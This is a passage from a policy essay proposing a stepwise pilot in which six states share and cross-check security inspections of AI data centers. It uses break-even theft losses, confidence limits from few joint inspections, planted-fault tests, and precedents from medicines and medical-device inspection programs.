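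A thief saves that $1.6 billion. The owner still has the model and may lose less, but the harm to everyone else could be far greater. Criminals could use the copy for cyberattacks in many countries, or a hostile state could use it to catch up in AI. If the combined losses came to $10 billion, *L* would exceed $50 million once the chance of theft passed 0.5 percent, and $200 million once it passed 2 percent. A serious fault in the protection of frontier weights could well create a higher chance of theft than that. If so, a second inspection is worth paying for even if the first inspectorate is very good.

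For a hall that holds only a bank's customer-service model, *L* might be $20 million, and Japan should accept the Norwegian report in every row of the table.

The six states should decide on second inspections together, because each may otherwise count only its own losses. Suppose *L* is $240 million, spread equally among them. Each would lose $40 million, which is below the starting case's threshold of $50 million, so none would pay for a second visit. Their combined loss would be almost five times the threshold. The joint committee could order the visit and divide the bill.

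### How little 20 joint inspections prove

The acceptance rule needs a value for *a*, and joint inspections seem the natural way to estimate how reliable a partner is. Suppose the states jointly inspect all 20 sites without a serious disagreement, which is a case where one team records a fault that could expose the weights and the other does not. If *d* is the true rate of such disagreements, the chance of seeing none in 20 inspections is (1 − *d*)²⁰, as with the observed visits. That chance falls to 5 percent when *d* is about 14 percent, so 20 inspections without one rule out only rates above about 14 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

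To lower that limit to 1 percent, the states would need about 300 clean inspections, just as inspectors need a sample of 300 chips to detect a 1 percent shortfall. At 20 inspections a year, this would take 15 years, and the sites would change a great deal in that time. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

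Even the 14 percent figure is too favorable, because it combines results from all six inspectorates. Japan wants to know about Norway's inspectors in particular, and it may see only three of their inspections. If those three produce no serious disagreement, the upper limit on Norway's rate of serious disagreement is still 63 percent.

Medicines regulators had the same problem. From December 2008 to December 2010, authorities from Australia, Europe and the United States coordinated their inspections of factories that make active ingredients for medicines. The European Medicines Agency's *Final report on the International API inspection Pilot Programme* (2011) describes nine joint inspections in which the teams always agreed on their conclusions and on a common list of faults. Nine agreements still leave an upper limit of about 28 percent on the rate of disagreement. But medicines regulators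 have many more factories to learn from. DCAT Value Chain Insights' *API Manufacturing Inspections* reports that the permanent program that followed covered 1,333 inspections in six years. At 20 inspections a year, the six states would need 67 years to do as many.

The nine agreements are also weaker evidence than they appear, because each team wrote one list after discussing its findings. Inspectors who were working together for the first time particularly wanted a meeting afterward to agree on the faults. Such a meeting improves the report but hides how often the inspectors would have disagreed without it. In the data-center pilot, each state's inspectors should submit written findings before they confer.

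Two teams can also agree because both missed the same fault, and more joint visits wouldn't solve that problem. The states need tests in which somebody knows the right answer, which they can create by planting faults. A team that finds 95 percent of serious faults and a team that finds 80 percent have very different break-even losses, but a test with 20 planted faults doesn't reliably distinguish them. If the pass mark is 19, the better team passes about three-quarters of the time and the weaker one 7 percent of the time. With 60 planted faults and a pass mark of 55, the better team passes 92 percent of the time and the weaker one about 1 percent.

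These tests probably overstate how well inspectors find faults, because the inspectors know that some have been planted. The tests also cover only the kinds of fault that the organizers have thought of.

An audit of the inspectorate's own process can draw on more cases. If each inspection records 50 findings, six inspections produce 300, and auditors can trace each one to its photograph, log or measurement. If all 300 have proper support, the upper limit on the share of unsupported findings is about 1 percent. This calculation is optimistic because one careless inspector could spoil many findings on the same visit. It also excludes faults that nobody recorded, but auditors can look for their causes, such as samples that the operator chose, rushed visits or a manager who removed findings from a draft.

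### The pilot, step by step

In a four-year pilot, the states could combine these kinds of evidence and rely more on each other's inspections only as results come in. They should agree on the pass conditions before the pilot starts.

| Step | What the states do | Pass condition | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Paper exchange (6 months) | Make one list of sites. Each state inspects one of its own and sends the report to the other five. | Every state can use at least 4 of the 5 reports it receives without asking for more | Officials plan visits without looking at the list |
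| 2. Observed visits (1 year) | Partners watch three inspections by each inspectorate, audit its process and test its team with 60 planted faults. | The team finds at least 55 faults and skips none of the agreed checks | The team misses most faults of one kind, such as network faults |
| 3. Joint visits (1 year) | Inspectors from two states visit each of the 20 sites and record their findings separately. | No serious disagreement, or one whose cause the states find and correct | Only the visiting inspectors ever record serious faults |
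| 4. Limited reliance (1 year) | States accept the simple checks at sites below the break-even loss, and recheck four of these sites at random. | The rechecks find no serious fault that the host missed, and partners cancel visits they had planned | Hosts record fewer faults once partners stop coming |
| 5. Review (6 months) | People who did not run the pilot compare the results with the original conditions. | They publish a result for every condition, including those the pilot failed | Someone drops a condition after seeing the results |

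The first four steps involve 6, 18, 20 and 24 visits, or 68 in total. At $0.5 million each, they would cost $34 million, or somewhat more if joint teams are larger. One year of 120 separate inspections would cost $60 million.

**Paper exchange.** The medicines pilot began with a shared list of factories, their products, and the dates of past and planned inspections. The authorities submitted 1,110 entries covering 642 factories, more than 230 of which interested at least two authorities. Sharing inspection reports was the tool they used most, because it was the easiest to organize, and they exchanged close to 100. Some still made duplicate visits, partly because planners hadn't consulted the list. For a later pilot on sterile medicines, EMA asked each authority to share its inspection plans for two years ahead, report outcomes monthly in English, and provide inspection reports on request.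 The data-center states could copy these terms, but their list will be harder to complete because the contracts that determine who uses a site are often secret.

Reports also have to be useful to every recipient. Regulators tested this in the 2014–2016 pilot for the single audit of medical-device factories. According to FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) Final Pilot Report* (2017), they wanted more than 80 percent of reports to support decisions by all four regulators taking part in the test. Only 36 of 61 sampled reports (59 percent) did, although three of the regulators reached the target individually. A shared target like this becomes harder to meet as members join. If each of five states can use 80 percent of reports, and their objections are unrelated, only about a third of the reports will suit all five. A separate target for each state is therefore fairer, and it shows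 which states' needs the reports don't meet.

The medical-device regulators originally planned to observe each auditing organization at work once, but raised this to three times. By the end of the three-year pilot, only 3 of 13 organizations had completed every requirement. The six states should expect some inspectorates to need longer than a year, and let the others go ahead without them.

Joint visits are the most expensive way to learn about a partner. The medicines authorities found that joint visits took so much extra work to organize that they could hold only a few, and that sharing work did not always free inspectors for other sites. If money is short, the states should cut joint visits before planted faults, because the faults provide more information about *a*.

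**Limited reliance.** Four random rechecks prove very little. Even if all four are clean, the host could still be missing something serious up to 53 percent of the time. The rechecks are useful mainly because a host that knows a partner may visit any site has a reason to stay careful. Partners should also track the number of faults recorded. If Norwegian inspectors recorded 12 per site while partners were present and 5 after they left, the sites may have improved or the inspectors may have become less thorough, and the partners should find out which before they accept more reports.

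Operators also have to take part. The medical-device regulators wanted about 330 factories in their pilot and got 161, and described participation as their main challenge. Companies that volunteer may also have the fewest faults, in which case the pilot would underestimate *p* for everyone else. The purchasing rule or legal duty suggested earlier would avoid both problems.

**Review.** The medical-device pilot set numerical targets in advance, which made its failures visible. It met five of its eight criteria, missed two and dropped one. The dropped criterion required regulators who read the same report to reach consistent conclusions more than 80 percent of the time. The regulators decided that this was impossible because each applied different rules. Their objection was reasonable, but dropping the criterion left no measure of how often they agreed. The FDA still said the pilot had "satisfactorily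 demonstrated the viability" of the program, as quoted by the consultancy Johner Institute. The data-center states can keep such a criterion if they apply it only to the checks they all carry out in the same way.

The reviewers should then put the measured costs and success rates into the acceptance rule. If Norway's inspectors found 48 of the 60 planted faults, or 80 percent, and the other values stayed the same, Japan would keep inspecting any site where it expected a missed fault to cost more than $50 million. If they found 57, or 95 percent, Japan could accept the simple checks at sites where it expected a missed fault to cost up to $200 million. The room with frontier weights might still need a second team.
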